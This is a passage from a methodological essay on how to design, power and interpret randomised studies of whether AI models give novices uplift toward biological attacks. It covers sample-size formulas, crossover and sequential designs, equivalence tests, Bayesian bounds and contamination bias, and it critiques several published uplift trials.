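In principle, the threshold should depend on the harm the uplift would cause. If 100 people attempted an attack and a model raised each person's chance of success from 1% to 2%, it would add one success on average. If five people tried, it would add 0.05. How much a doubling matters therefore depends on how many people would try and how bad a success would be, and an uplift study measures neither. Studies of written plans have a further problem, because nobody knows how many points on a grader's scale correspond to a given change in a real attack's chance of success.

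The Los Alamos team argues in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift should be defined according to an explicit description of the attacker. For one kind of attacker, the right outcome to measure might be whether participants finish a procedure, and for another it might be how much of a harmless substitute they produce. Describing the attacker helps researchers choose what to measure, but someone must still decide how much of an increase is too much.

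Vaccaro and colleagues make the most concrete proposal. They suggest that researchers choose the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, such as a fivefold ratio, and recruit enough participants for 95% power to detect it. Basing the sample size on that effect is sensible, because effect sizes from earlier studies are little help in judging how large an effect would be harmful.

The fivefold example is less useful. RAND's internet-only teams averaged 3.52 out of 9, so even if every team with a model had scored 9, the ratio would have been only 2.6. The highest ratio in Vaccaro and colleagues' own survey of public studies is 2.5, so a study designed to detect a ratio of 5 could miss every effect in that survey.

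A study designed to detect a fivefold increase could be very small. If 10% of novices can do a task unaided and 50% can do it with a model, about 25 people in each arm give roughly 95% power to detect the difference. The same number would give at most a one in four chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%. OpenAI's study had 25 people in each arm, and Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the underpowered ones.

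A ratio also doesn't determine the sample size without a baseline success rate. A fivefold increase from 1% to 5% needs almost 400 people per arm for the same power. It would be clearer to state the smallest effect of concern as a pair of success rates, such as 2% and 6%, or as a number of points on a particular scale.

### The formula for average scores

Once researchers have chosen an effect, they can work out the number of participants from the standard error. With *n* people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. Two requirements then determine *n*:

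1. To be significant, the observed difference must exceed a certain number of standard errors, written z_alpha. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.96.
2. The observed difference will vary around the true effect, so the true effect must lie some way above that cut-off for the study to clear it reliably. This extra distance, z_beta, is 0.84 standard errors for 80% power and 1.64 for 95%.

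The true effect *d* must therefore equal (z_alpha + z_beta) × √(2/n). Solving for *n* gives

n per arm = 2 × (z_alpha + z_beta)² / d²

For half a standard deviation and 80% power, this is 2 × 2.80² / 0.25, or 63 people in each arm. The next table gives other cases. (The t-test needs one or two more people per arm than the formula gives.)

| True effect, d | 80% power, alpha 0.05 | 95% power, alpha 0.05 | 80% power, alpha 0.005 |
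|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 650 | 666 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 104 | 107 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 41 | 42 |

Halving the effect size *d* quadruples the number of participants needed, because that number is proportional to 1/*d*². The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. If they were split into two equal arms, the study would have 80% power only for differences in average scores of at least 0.53 standard deviations. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants, which is roughly the number needed to detect an effect of 0.2.

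The last two columns are almost the same, so the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for requires about as many participants as the alpha of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines*. Meeting both at once would take 159 people per arm for an effect of half a standard deviation. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would take about 170 to 300 people per arm at 80% power and an alpha of 0.005.

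*Principles and Guidelines* notes that testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. Each group's effect is estimated from only half the sample, and the uncertainty in both estimates carries over into the comparison. If a model helps students more than it helps experts, and the two gains differ by half a standard deviation, a study would need about 500 people to detect the difference.

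Contamination also raises the number of participants needed. In the earlier example, where one in five control participants secretly used a model, an effect of 0.5 would shrink to 0.4, and the study would need 98 people per arm instead of 63. Money may therefore be better spent on supervising the control arm than on recruiting more people.

### The formula for success rates

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the spread of the results depends on the success rates themselves. If p₁ is the rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people in each arm is approximately

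n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power would require about 250 people per arm (6.18 × 0.1762 / 0.00436). With Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, it would require about 280.

| Success rate without the model | Doubling, 80% power | Doubling, 95% power | Fivefold, 80% power | Fivefold, 95% power |
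|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 3,200 | 220 | 390 |
| 6.6% | 250 | 440 | 25 | 44 |
| 10% | 155 | 270 | 13 | 23 |
| 30% | 31 | 54 | impossible | impossible |

The smallest numbers in the table are rough because the formula, like the z-test, is unreliable when there are few successes. Even so, the baseline matters as much as the size of the effect. Detecting a doubling from 1% takes nearly 60 times as many participants as detecting a doubling from 30%.

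The formula's result is also only as accurate as the guesses researchers put into it. Active Site's planners assumed success rates that turned out to be far too high. To make better guesses, researchers need data from earlier studies, and much of that is unavailable. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. They also found that published reports often leave out important details of the method.

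### What a large study costs

Suppose that someone repeated the RAND study with enough teams to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. They would need 63 teams in each arm, each with three members working up to 80 hours:

126 teams × 3 people × 80 hours = 30,240 hours

That is about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour, depending on the task, and at those rates wages alone would total $0.85 million to $1.5 million. Laboratory trials take even more time. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require 500 people, who would spend 78,000 hours in the laboratory if they all attended Active Site's 39 four-hour sessions.

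The need for expert graders also limits the size of a study. RAND asked eight specialists to score its plans, and having eight specialists score 126 plans would require about 1,000 ratings. If each rating took an hour, the grading would add up to half a year's work for one person. More experts could share the work, but few people are both qualified to judge a biological attack plan and cleared to read one.

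Larger studies also have to vet more people. For every participant it could use, the Amazon team invited more than 13 people and vetted almost four. At those rates, a study would have to invite more than 17,000 people and vet nearly 5,000 to get the 1,300 participants needed to detect an effect of 0.2 with 95% power. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited mostly through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches. These methods find people quickly, but adding more volunteers from the same source makes a result more precise without making the participants any more like real attackers.

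Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pay jointly for trials or that government institutes could run them, and the Los Alamos team suggests a consortium. But four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and Righetti writes that developers typically have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

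Safety, as well as cost, is a reason to limit the number of participants. Everyone in a planning exercise practises thinking like an attacker, and those in the model arm may see answers that a public product would refuse to give. One compromise is to put fewer people in the model arm than in the control arm. For an effect of half a standard deviation, 47 people with a model and 94 without give the same power as 63 in each arm. The unequal design needs 15 more people in total, but 16 fewer use the model.

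Harmless substitute tasks avoid more of the hazard. Scale AI, which ran the study by Zhang and colleagues with several partners, notes that the work was entirely digital and that anyone misusing the knowledge would still have to apply it in a laboratory. A substitute is useful only if performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous task, however many people take part. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test this, but their standard is unclear. Their main text gives an example in which the substitute explains at least 25% of the variation in the target task, a correlation of at least 0.5. Their appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%.

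### Reducing the noise

Since recruiting is hard, it makes sense to get more information from each participant. In the formula, *d* is the gain divided by the spread of scores, so narrowing the spread has the same effect as adding people.

In *blocked randomisation*, researchers sort participants into groups of similar people, called blocks, and randomise within each block. Suppose that 10 of 20 participants are experienced with language models. If researchers split the 20 at random into two arms of ten, one arm will get at least seven of the experienced people about 18% of the time. If they randomise the experienced and inexperienced people separately, each arm gets five of each. The analysis must then account for the blocks, or the test will treat the differences between them as noise even though the design has balanced them across the arms. If the blocks explain a fifth of the variation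 in scores, the study needs a fifth fewer people. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends blocking for studies with fewer than 500 participants.

Adjusting for baseline scores can reduce the number of participants a study needs. Participants take a short test before randomisation, and the analysis uses it to predict how well each person would do anyway. Only the variation in final scores that the test cannot predict remains as noise. If the correlation between the baseline and final scores is *ρ*, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.6, a study that would have needed 63 people per arm needs about 40.

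Subtracting the baseline from the final score instead is less efficient. The factor is then 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.8 for a correlation of 0.6, so the study would need 50 people per arm. For a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.4 and the study would need 88 people per arm, more than it would need without a baseline test.

Researchers have to measure the baseline before randomisation, because access to the model could otherwise affect it. The baseline can avoid attack planning altogether, since a test of general biology and a harmless research exercise might predict performance quite well. These tasks would not expose participants to new hazardous information.

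Training participants to use AI can also reduce noise. People differ widely in how well they use chatbots, which spreads out the scores in the model arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that some studies train all participants at the start to narrow these differences. Most of the practitioners interviewed for it thought participants in safety tests should be trained or already know the tools. The result then applies to trained users, which suits a study of what a determined attacker could do but not one of what an average person would do.

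### Several tasks for each person

Giving each participant several tasks and averaging the scores also reduces noise, as with total accuracy in the OpenAI study. If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of *r*, then using *k* tasks multiplies the required number of people by

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

This table uses a correlation of 0.3, a model that raises every score by half a standard deviation, and a two-sided test with 80% power.

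| Tasks per person | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 23 |
| No limit | 19 |

The first few extra tasks per person greatly reduce the number of participants needed, but later ones barely change it. The number never falls below *r* times the original, because some people are better at every task and only adding participants averages out that difference. If the tasks are very similar, with a correlation *r* of 0.8, even unlimited tasks per person would only reduce the number from 63 to 50.

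A mixed model like the one described for the OpenAI study can analyse such data when people complete different numbers of tasks. The Los Alamos team's proposal to divide a laboratory procedure into segments has a similar benefit, because every participant then provides a result for each segment.

### Looking at the results early

Researchers do not have to fix the exact number of participants in advance. In a *sequential* design, they analyse the data at planned points and stop if the answer is already clear. They cannot apply the usual 5% test each time, because every look adds another chance of a false alarm. The overall false-alarm rate rises to about 8% with two looks and 14% with five.

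The standard solution is to demand stronger evidence early on. With the O'Brien-Fleming method, a common version, a study with one look halfway through needs a p-value below about 0.005 at that point or below 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This barely changes the maximum number of participants, which rises from 126 to about 127 for a study planned around an effect of half a standard deviation. If the model's true effect were twice as large as planned for, the study would stop after about 64 people nearly nine times out of ten. If the effect were as large as planned, it would stop early about one time in five.

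Stopping early suits uplift studies when the model is very helpful, because the effect would be clear quickly and fewer people would have to use the model. Stopping early because the model seems useless is riskier. The study would then have a null result and a wide confidence interval, the same combination that makes the small studies hard to interpret.

Researchers can also use a halfway check to correct bad assumptions about the success rate. If they check the overall rate without separating the arms, they learn whether successes are rarer than expected but not which arm is ahead, so the check adds little risk of a false alarm. They could then recruit more people, provided participants start in waves rather than all at once.

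Righetti also imagines a "continuous" trial, which would keep recruiting as new models are released. It would need to keep adding people to the control arm too. Otherwise it would compare this year's model users with last year's internet users, and mix the effect of the new model with changes in search engines and in the volunteers.

Testing several models against one control arm would take fewer participants than running a separate trial for each. Four separate trials with 63 people in each arm need 504 participants. One trial with a shared control arm could have the same power for each model with about 282, of whom 47 would use each model and 94 would be in the control arm. But the four comparisons would no longer be independent, and an unusually weak control arm would make every model look more dangerous than it is.

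### Working both with and without the model

A *crossover* design, in which each person works once with the model and once without it, reduces the number of participants needed the most. A random half of the participants use the model first, and the other half use it second. The analysis subtracts each person's score without the model from their score with it, which removes the effect of that person's general ability. If one participant scores 2 without the model and 3 with it, and another scores 7 without it and 8 with it, both gain one point despite their very different scores.

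The number of people needed in total is

N = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (z_alpha + z_beta)² / d²

where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two scores. With a correlation of 0.6 and an effect of half a standard deviation, this gives 0.8 × 7.85 / 0.25, or about 25 people. A study with separate arms would need 126. Even with no correlation, the crossover would need only 63, because everyone contributes a score to both conditions.

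Part of this advantage depends on the second session being a fair repeat of the first. People usually do better the second time, whatever tools they have. Suppose the model adds 1 point to a person's score and practice adds 0.5 points in the second session. People who start without the model will seem to gain 1.5 points from it, and people who start with it will seem to gain 0.5. Averaging the two groups gives the correct gain of 1 point. If everyone used the model second, the study would report a gain of 1.5 points. Amazon's two-day comparison is open to this error.

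*Carry-over* is harder to deal with. In medicine, researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body before they start the next treatment, but waiting does not reliably make people forget what a chatbot taught them. Suppose that participants who use the model first remember enough to score 0.4 points more in their session without it. Their apparent gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average over both orders falls from 1 to 0.8. The design would then understate the uplift by a fifth, which is more dangerous in a safety study than overstating it.

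If researchers suspect carry-over, they can analyse only the first sessions, which form an ordinary randomised study. But 25 people then make two groups of 12 or 13, with less than a 25% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. A crossover study also needs two different scenarios of similar difficulty, because participants cannot plan the same attack afresh, and each participant sees twice as much hazardous material. The design suits short, self-contained questions better than long plans.

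### Ten novices and about 400 answers

Zhang and colleagues used repeated measurement on a large scale. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. The participants fell into two groups with different designs:

- Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone.
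- The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding or design task, in one condition only.

People in the model condition could choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores were higher with models on seven of the eight task sets. For example, the average score on a virology test was 0.28 with models and 0.05 without, and on a test about human pathogens it was 0.41 compared with 0.10.

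These differences are large, and comparing people with themselves works well for finding them with so few participants. The written part had 206 questions, most of them answered by two people, so the ten novices produced about 400 answers, or 40 each. A study that asked each person for a single plan would have produced much less information from ten people.

But 400 answers from ten people are not equivalent to answers from 400 people. Models may help some novices much more than others, and asking the same people more questions cannot show how much the benefit varies among people who did not take part. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 0.5 between people, and single answers vary around each person's own level with a standard deviation of 1. If ten people each answer 20 questions with a model and 20 without, the standard error is 0.19. Doubling the number of questions reduces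 it by only 7%, while doubling the number of people reduces it by 29%. With ten people, the standard error cannot fall below 0.16, however many questions they answer.

The small number of people matters even more for rare abilities. If one novice in ten is exceptionally good at getting help from a model, a group of ten will include nobody like that about 35% of the time. The ten were also an unusual group. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly paid staff working in person, and some of the study's participants already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts.

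In the alternating design, as in other crossover studies, a participant who learned a concept from a model could apply that concept to the next question, answered without a model, which would make the measured uplift too small. The order was also fixed, so participants could tell which condition came next. Randomizing the order within each pair of questions would have kept the design just as balanced and made the next condition harder to predict.

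The coding and design tasks had the opposite weakness. They involved more people, but only about 15 did each task, divided between the two conditions. The long virology design task was the only one of the eight sets without an advantage for models, with average scores of 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. A comparison of seven people with eight has 80% power only for effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, so the models could have helped quite a lot without the study detecting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that models made little difference because everyone received a key research paper, which is also plausible. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, so one person could give up to 26 answers on a 13-hour task. Those answers show how a person's work developed but add almost nothing to the number of independent observations.

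Counting the same person more than once can distort descriptions of participants as well as tests of effects. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their percentages are consistent with totals of 77 people with models and 68 without, but the study had only 57 participants. The analysis probably counted each person once per task set. If so, the ten people who worked on many sets influenced the 89.6% much more than the 47 who typically did one task.

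## What a null result can rule out

When an uplift study finds no significant difference, readers can conclude that the model gives no meaningful uplift only if the study would probably have detected such uplift had there been any. The probability of detecting it is the study's power. Readers often draw this conclusion from the null result alone, but it does not follow if power is low, however carefully the researchers ran the study.

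Despite the usual warning, absence of evidence can be evidence of absence if the search was thorough. Someone who searches every room of a house for a cat and doesn't find it has good evidence that the cat is out, but a glance through the front door would provide almost none.

### Before and after a null result

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose researchers study 1,000 models, of which 300 improve novices' plans by half a standard deviation and 700 don't help at all. Before any study, a given model therefore has a 30% chance of giving real uplift. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 35 of the 700 models that don't help produce a significant result and 665 produce a null.

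If each study has 11% power, as RAND's comparison of four teams with eight did for an effect of this size, the researchers detect 33 of the 300 helpful models and miss 267. The chance that a model with a null result is nevertheless helpful is

267 / (267 + 665) = 0.29

The null result lowers the probability that the model helps from 30% to 29%. With 90% power, the researchers would miss only 30 helpful models, and the probability after a null result would be 30 / (30 + 665), or about 4%.

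| Power | Helpful models missed, out of 300 | Chance of real uplift after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 267 | 29% |
| 50% | 150 | 18% |
| 80% | 60 | 8% |
| 90% | 30 | 4% |
| 95% | 15 | 2% |

The 30% is invented, and people will disagree about the right starting point. Someone who started at 70% would end at 69% after the weak study and 20% after the strong one.

The calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, although the estimate itself is more informative. RAND's teams with a model scored slightly lower than those without, and accounting for that would reduce the 30% to about one in six. The calculation also assumes uplift has a single size. A study with 90% power to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation has only about 37% power to detect one of a quarter, so if real uplift is that small, a null result leaves its probability at 22%.

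### The upper end of the interval

With a confidence interval, researchers don't have to pick one effect size in advance. For a safety question, the most relevant figure is the interval's upper end, the largest uplift still compatible with the data. In the Active Site trial, the risk ratio for completing the core laboratory sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make such novices five times as likely to succeed under those conditions, but it does not rule out that they doubled the success rate.

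A ratio as high as 2.62 is most plausible if the internet arm was lucky and its true rate was below 6.6%. Among all pairs of rates with that ratio, about 3.2% with the internet alone and 8.4% with a model fit the results best. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62, which gives 17%, therefore overstates how high the true rate with a model could be. Measured as a difference, the upper end is a gain of about 7 percentage points.

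Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. The primary outcome alone cannot support this, because it does not rule out a doubling, which most people would call substantial. They describe the result better in their discussion, where they concede that the low completion rates limit how informative it is.

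### Testing whether an effect is small

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers follow a non-significant result with an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the model has no effect and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large and looks for evidence that it is small. The standard version, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, works like this:

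1. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, such as one point on the scoring scale. Effects smaller than the margin are too small to matter for the decision.
2. They test the assumption that the model raises scores by at least one point, and reject it if the observed gain is far enough below that (p < 0.05, one-sided).
3. They test the assumption that the model lowers scores by at least one point in the same way.
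4. If they can reject both assumptions, they conclude that the true effect is less than one point in either direction.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

A safety claim needs only the upper test (step 2), because a model that makes attack plans worse is no danger. Using one test also requires fewer participants. With a margin of half a standard deviation and a model that truly has no effect, a study needs about 50 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing the upper test, compared with 69 for the same chance of passing both.

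Four invented studies show how the two kinds of test can give conflicting results. Each has a standard deviation of 2 points and a margin of 1 point.

| People per arm | Observed gain | Ordinary test (two-sided) | 95% upper limit (one-sided) | Is a one-point gain ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | not significant | 1.75 | no |
| 100 | 0.2 | not significant | 0.67 | yes |
| 100 | 0.8 | significant | 1.27 | no |
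| 400 | 0.4 | significant | 0.63 | yes |

A literature review would list both studies with a gain of 0.2 as "no significant difference", but only the larger one supports a claim of safety. The study with 400 people per arm found real uplift that is too small to matter by its own standard.

For the Active Site trial, the one-sided upper limit on the risk ratio is about 2.2, calculated with the method Hong and colleagues used for their interval. The data would therefore reject a threefold increase (p = 0.01) but not a doubling (p = 0.07). These tests are post hoc, since the researchers designed the trial to test whether models help, not whether any help is small.

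A margin chosen after the results are known proves very little, because anyone who has seen an upper limit of 2.2 can declare that only a ratio of 2.5 would have been worrying. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a study tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or is exploratory, so that readers can see what it was meant to show.

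Ruling out small effects takes many participants. If models had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded in each arm, a study would need roughly 370 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The required number grows if the model does help a little. It quadruples when the true effect is half the margin, from 50 to about 200 per arm in the earlier example.

### What a Bayesian bound adds

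The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often, over many studies, the method produces an interval that contains the true effect. It is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true effect, which is what a 95% credible interval gives.

From their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift on a laboratory task is probably modest, with a 95% credible upper bound of 2.62 on the ratio. This bound applies to one typical task, including tasks that nobody in the trial attempted. The planned confidence interval happens to have the same upper end, but it is for completing the whole core sequence.

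A direct probability requires a *prior*, a statement of which effects were plausible before the data came in. Suppose two readers apply different priors to the core-sequence result. One is a sceptic who thinks models probably make no difference and is 95% sure the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. The other is worried, expects a doubling, and is 95% sure the ratio lies between 1 and 4.

| Reader | Upper end of the 95% credible interval | Chance that models at least double success |
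|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1.7 | 1% |
| Worried reader | 2.9 | 22% |

The trial had only nine successes, so the answer depends largely on the prior. With 90 successes divided in the same proportion, the upper ends would have been about 1.2 and 1.4, and the readers would have nearly agreed.

Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative", meaning that the priors give slightly less weight to extreme values. This is a sensible default, but anyone using a credible bound to argue that a model is safe should also report the bound calculated with a worried reader's prior. If that bound is still below the margin, the argument does not depend on an optimistic prior.

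### The cost of being wrong

How low the probability of uplift must be before a developer can ignore it depends on the costs of the two errors. It makes sense to restrict a model if

probability of uplift × cost of a miss > probability of no uplift × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, restriction is worthwhile whenever the probability of uplift exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. A null result from the weak study in the Bayes example leaves a 29% chance of uplift, so it does not justify relaxing restrictions. A null result from the study with 90% power leaves a 4% chance, which is just low enough to justify relaxing them.

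The same reasoning applies to the significance level. If misses are the worse error, as Vaccaro and colleagues hold, a more lenient level makes sense. The next table uses the same 1,000 models, 300 of which help by half a standard deviation, and assumes a one-sided test with 25 people in each arm. The less serious error counts as one unit of loss.

| Significance level | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if both errors cost the same | If a miss costs 20 times as much | If a false alarm costs 5 times as much |
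|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 242 | 4 | 246 | 4,850 | 260 |
| 0.05 | 138 | 35 | 173 | 2,800 | 313 |
| 0.20 | 53 | 140 | 193 | 1,210 | 753 |

Each of the three significance levels is the best choice under one of the three assumptions about how harmful errors would be. When missing a real effect could be catastrophic, there is no special reason to use the conventional 0.05, and researchers who use it anyway are making an unstated judgement about those harms.

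The objection to lax standards is that false alarms also do harm. At a significance level of 0.20, 36% of the alarms in this example are false, compared with 18% at 0.05 and 6% at 0.005. The harm is greater in biology because a needless restriction would also hinder useful research. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that the technologies that raise concern can also speed up work on vaccines, antimicrobials and diagnostics. Officials who have acted on several false alarms may also ignore the next alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* justifies its strict level of 0.005 partly by noting that early findings in a new field set precedents. It also cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data.

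An alarm could lead to a second study instead of a ban, and the developer could keep temporary safeguards in place until that study is finished. If researchers test every model at a significance threshold of 0.20 and repeat the study only for models with an alarm, they get about 203 true alarms and 28 false ones. Testing once at 0.05 gives 162 true alarms and 35 false ones. The two-step approach therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds, but it needs about 39% more participants.

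A stricter significance threshold also does not always favour releasing a model. A false claim that uplift is below some margin could be disastrous, and a stricter threshold makes that claim harder to support. At a significance level of 0.005, an equivalence test on the Active Site trial could exclude only ratios above about 3.6, instead of 2.2. So it is consistent to demand strong evidence before publishing that a model causes uplift or declaring that it does not, and to demand precautions while the evidence supports neither claim. *Principles and Guidelines* allows for this by asking researchers to grade evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

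I think the objection is strongest when precautions are hard to reverse or burden people who had no part in the study, such as researchers whose university laboratory loses access to a tool.

### What more participants cannot fix

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose that using a model improves plans by 0.5 standard deviations, but the measured effect is half that because some people in the model arm rarely use the model and some in the control arm use one against the rules. With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations, which excludes the true effect.

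If the model helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

measured effect = true effect × (share of model arm using it − share of control arm using it)

The required sample grows with the square of the dilution. The figures in this table are for a true effect of half a standard deviation, a two-sided test and 80% power.

| Model arm using a model | Control arm using a model | Measured effect | People needed per arm |
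|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 63 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.4 | 98 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.3 | 174 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.2 | 392 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1 | 1,570 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers keep everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis, an approach called *intention to treat*. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect among people whose use depended on their assignment, the *complier average causal effect*. In the simplest case, they divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the arms. This removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision, because the interval widens by the same factor. If use differs by 50 percentage points, a study that rules out a measured effect above 0.3 rules out effects of use only above 0.6.

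The correction works only if researchers know which participants used which models. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasts uplift studies with drug trials, in which patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Control participants in an uplift study can open a chatbot on their phones. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour, without performance bonuses. This is plausible, but participants paid this way also had less reason to try hard than a real attacker would. Some of the interviewed experts suggest an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules.

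Weak use in the model arm is harder to define. In the Active Site trial, participants in that arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The cutoff for weak use is a matter of judgement, and the corrected estimate depends on it.

A model's refusal rate can change during a study. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more often after an update and the earlier version was no longer available. A three-month study that spanned such an update would average over two different systems, and adding participants would only make that average more precise. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

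A short study exaggerates a model's benefit if the model mainly saves time, because the control arm might have caught up later. It hides the benefit if people need practice before the model is useful to them. Another interviewee expects little uplift among people who have never used such tools, but thinks the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training.

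A null result also applies only to the tasks in the study. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so their trial could not show whether models help people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees says researchers have to narrow the task to study anything at all, but finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others.

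Finally, the models tested are often obsolete by the time the results appear. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published its results in February 2026, warning that these may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". How well people use a given model can also change after its release. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who says studies tend to confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they could use it a few years after its release. A null result can at best answer the first question.

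Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human studies, and keeping new trials for spot checks. This would be much faster, but the predictions can be no better than the studies used to fit the regression. If most of those studies are null results with wide intervals, they will provide little information for fitting it.

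### The average user and the exceptional one

Most studies measure the average effect, so even a precise estimate of zero can miss a serious risk. For example, if a model raises the scores of one user in ten by 1.8 standard deviations and misleads the other nine, lowering their scores by 0.2 each, the average effect is zero. No sample size would reveal a difference in average scores, although a tenth of users have become much more capable.

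A small trial that compares average scores can easily miss a large gain confined to a few users. If one user in 20 gains two standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 1,570 people per arm. Researchers could instead compare the share of people who score at least two standard deviations above the control average. That share would rise from 2.3% to 4.7%, which takes about 920 people per arm to detect. This comparison needs fewer people because the effect is concentrated among high scorers, although splitting scores at a cut-off usually wastes information.

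The choice of test also affects whether a study can detect a large gain by one participant. Gupta and colleagues, who reported no material uplift in biology, used a rank test to compare 49 people who planned with the model from the start with 90 who planned without it. If one participant had gained three standard deviations, the average of the 49 would have risen by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect on the rank test would have been even smaller.

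Paskov and colleagues note that decisions in this area often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, not on average effects. Researchers can partly address this by comparing the spread of scores as well as their averages. In the example with an average effect of zero, the standard deviation in the model arm would typically rise by about 17%. Researchers can also test whether some types of people benefit more. For the task of growing cells, Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect depended on nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90) or on previous experience of biology (p = 0.27) or language models (p = 0.12). But tests for such differences have less power than a test of the effect itself, so these null results are weaker than the main one.

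In a trial with separate arms, each person works either with the model or without it, so researchers can't see what an outstanding model user would have achieved alone. RAND's top-scoring "black" cell, for example, never worked without a model. To identify exceptional users, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly under both conditions.

### Are novices the right people to test?

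Some critics think that novices are the wrong population to test, mainly because people with some training should benefit from a better model first. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. These critics argue that developers who wait for uplift to appear among novices will notice the danger late. They also point out that past attackers included trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and US authorities attributed the 2001 letter attacks to a senior biodefence researcher.

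One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber specialists. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs has about 1,500 people for every PhD. If the intention to cause mass harm is equally rare in both groups, nearly all potential attackers are outside the profession, and enabling even a small share of them could matter more than helping the specialists. A model also has less to add for specialists, because many of them can already do much of the work.

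Whether a model adds more successful attacks by novices or by trained people depends on each group's chance of success as well as its number of attempts. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.5% and a trained person's from 20% to 30%. The risk ratio is 5 for novices and only 1.5 for trained people, but the model would add four successes per thousand attempts by novices and a hundred per thousand by trained people. A study that reported only risk ratios would therefore misidentify the group with more added successes unless novices made more than 25 times as many attempts.

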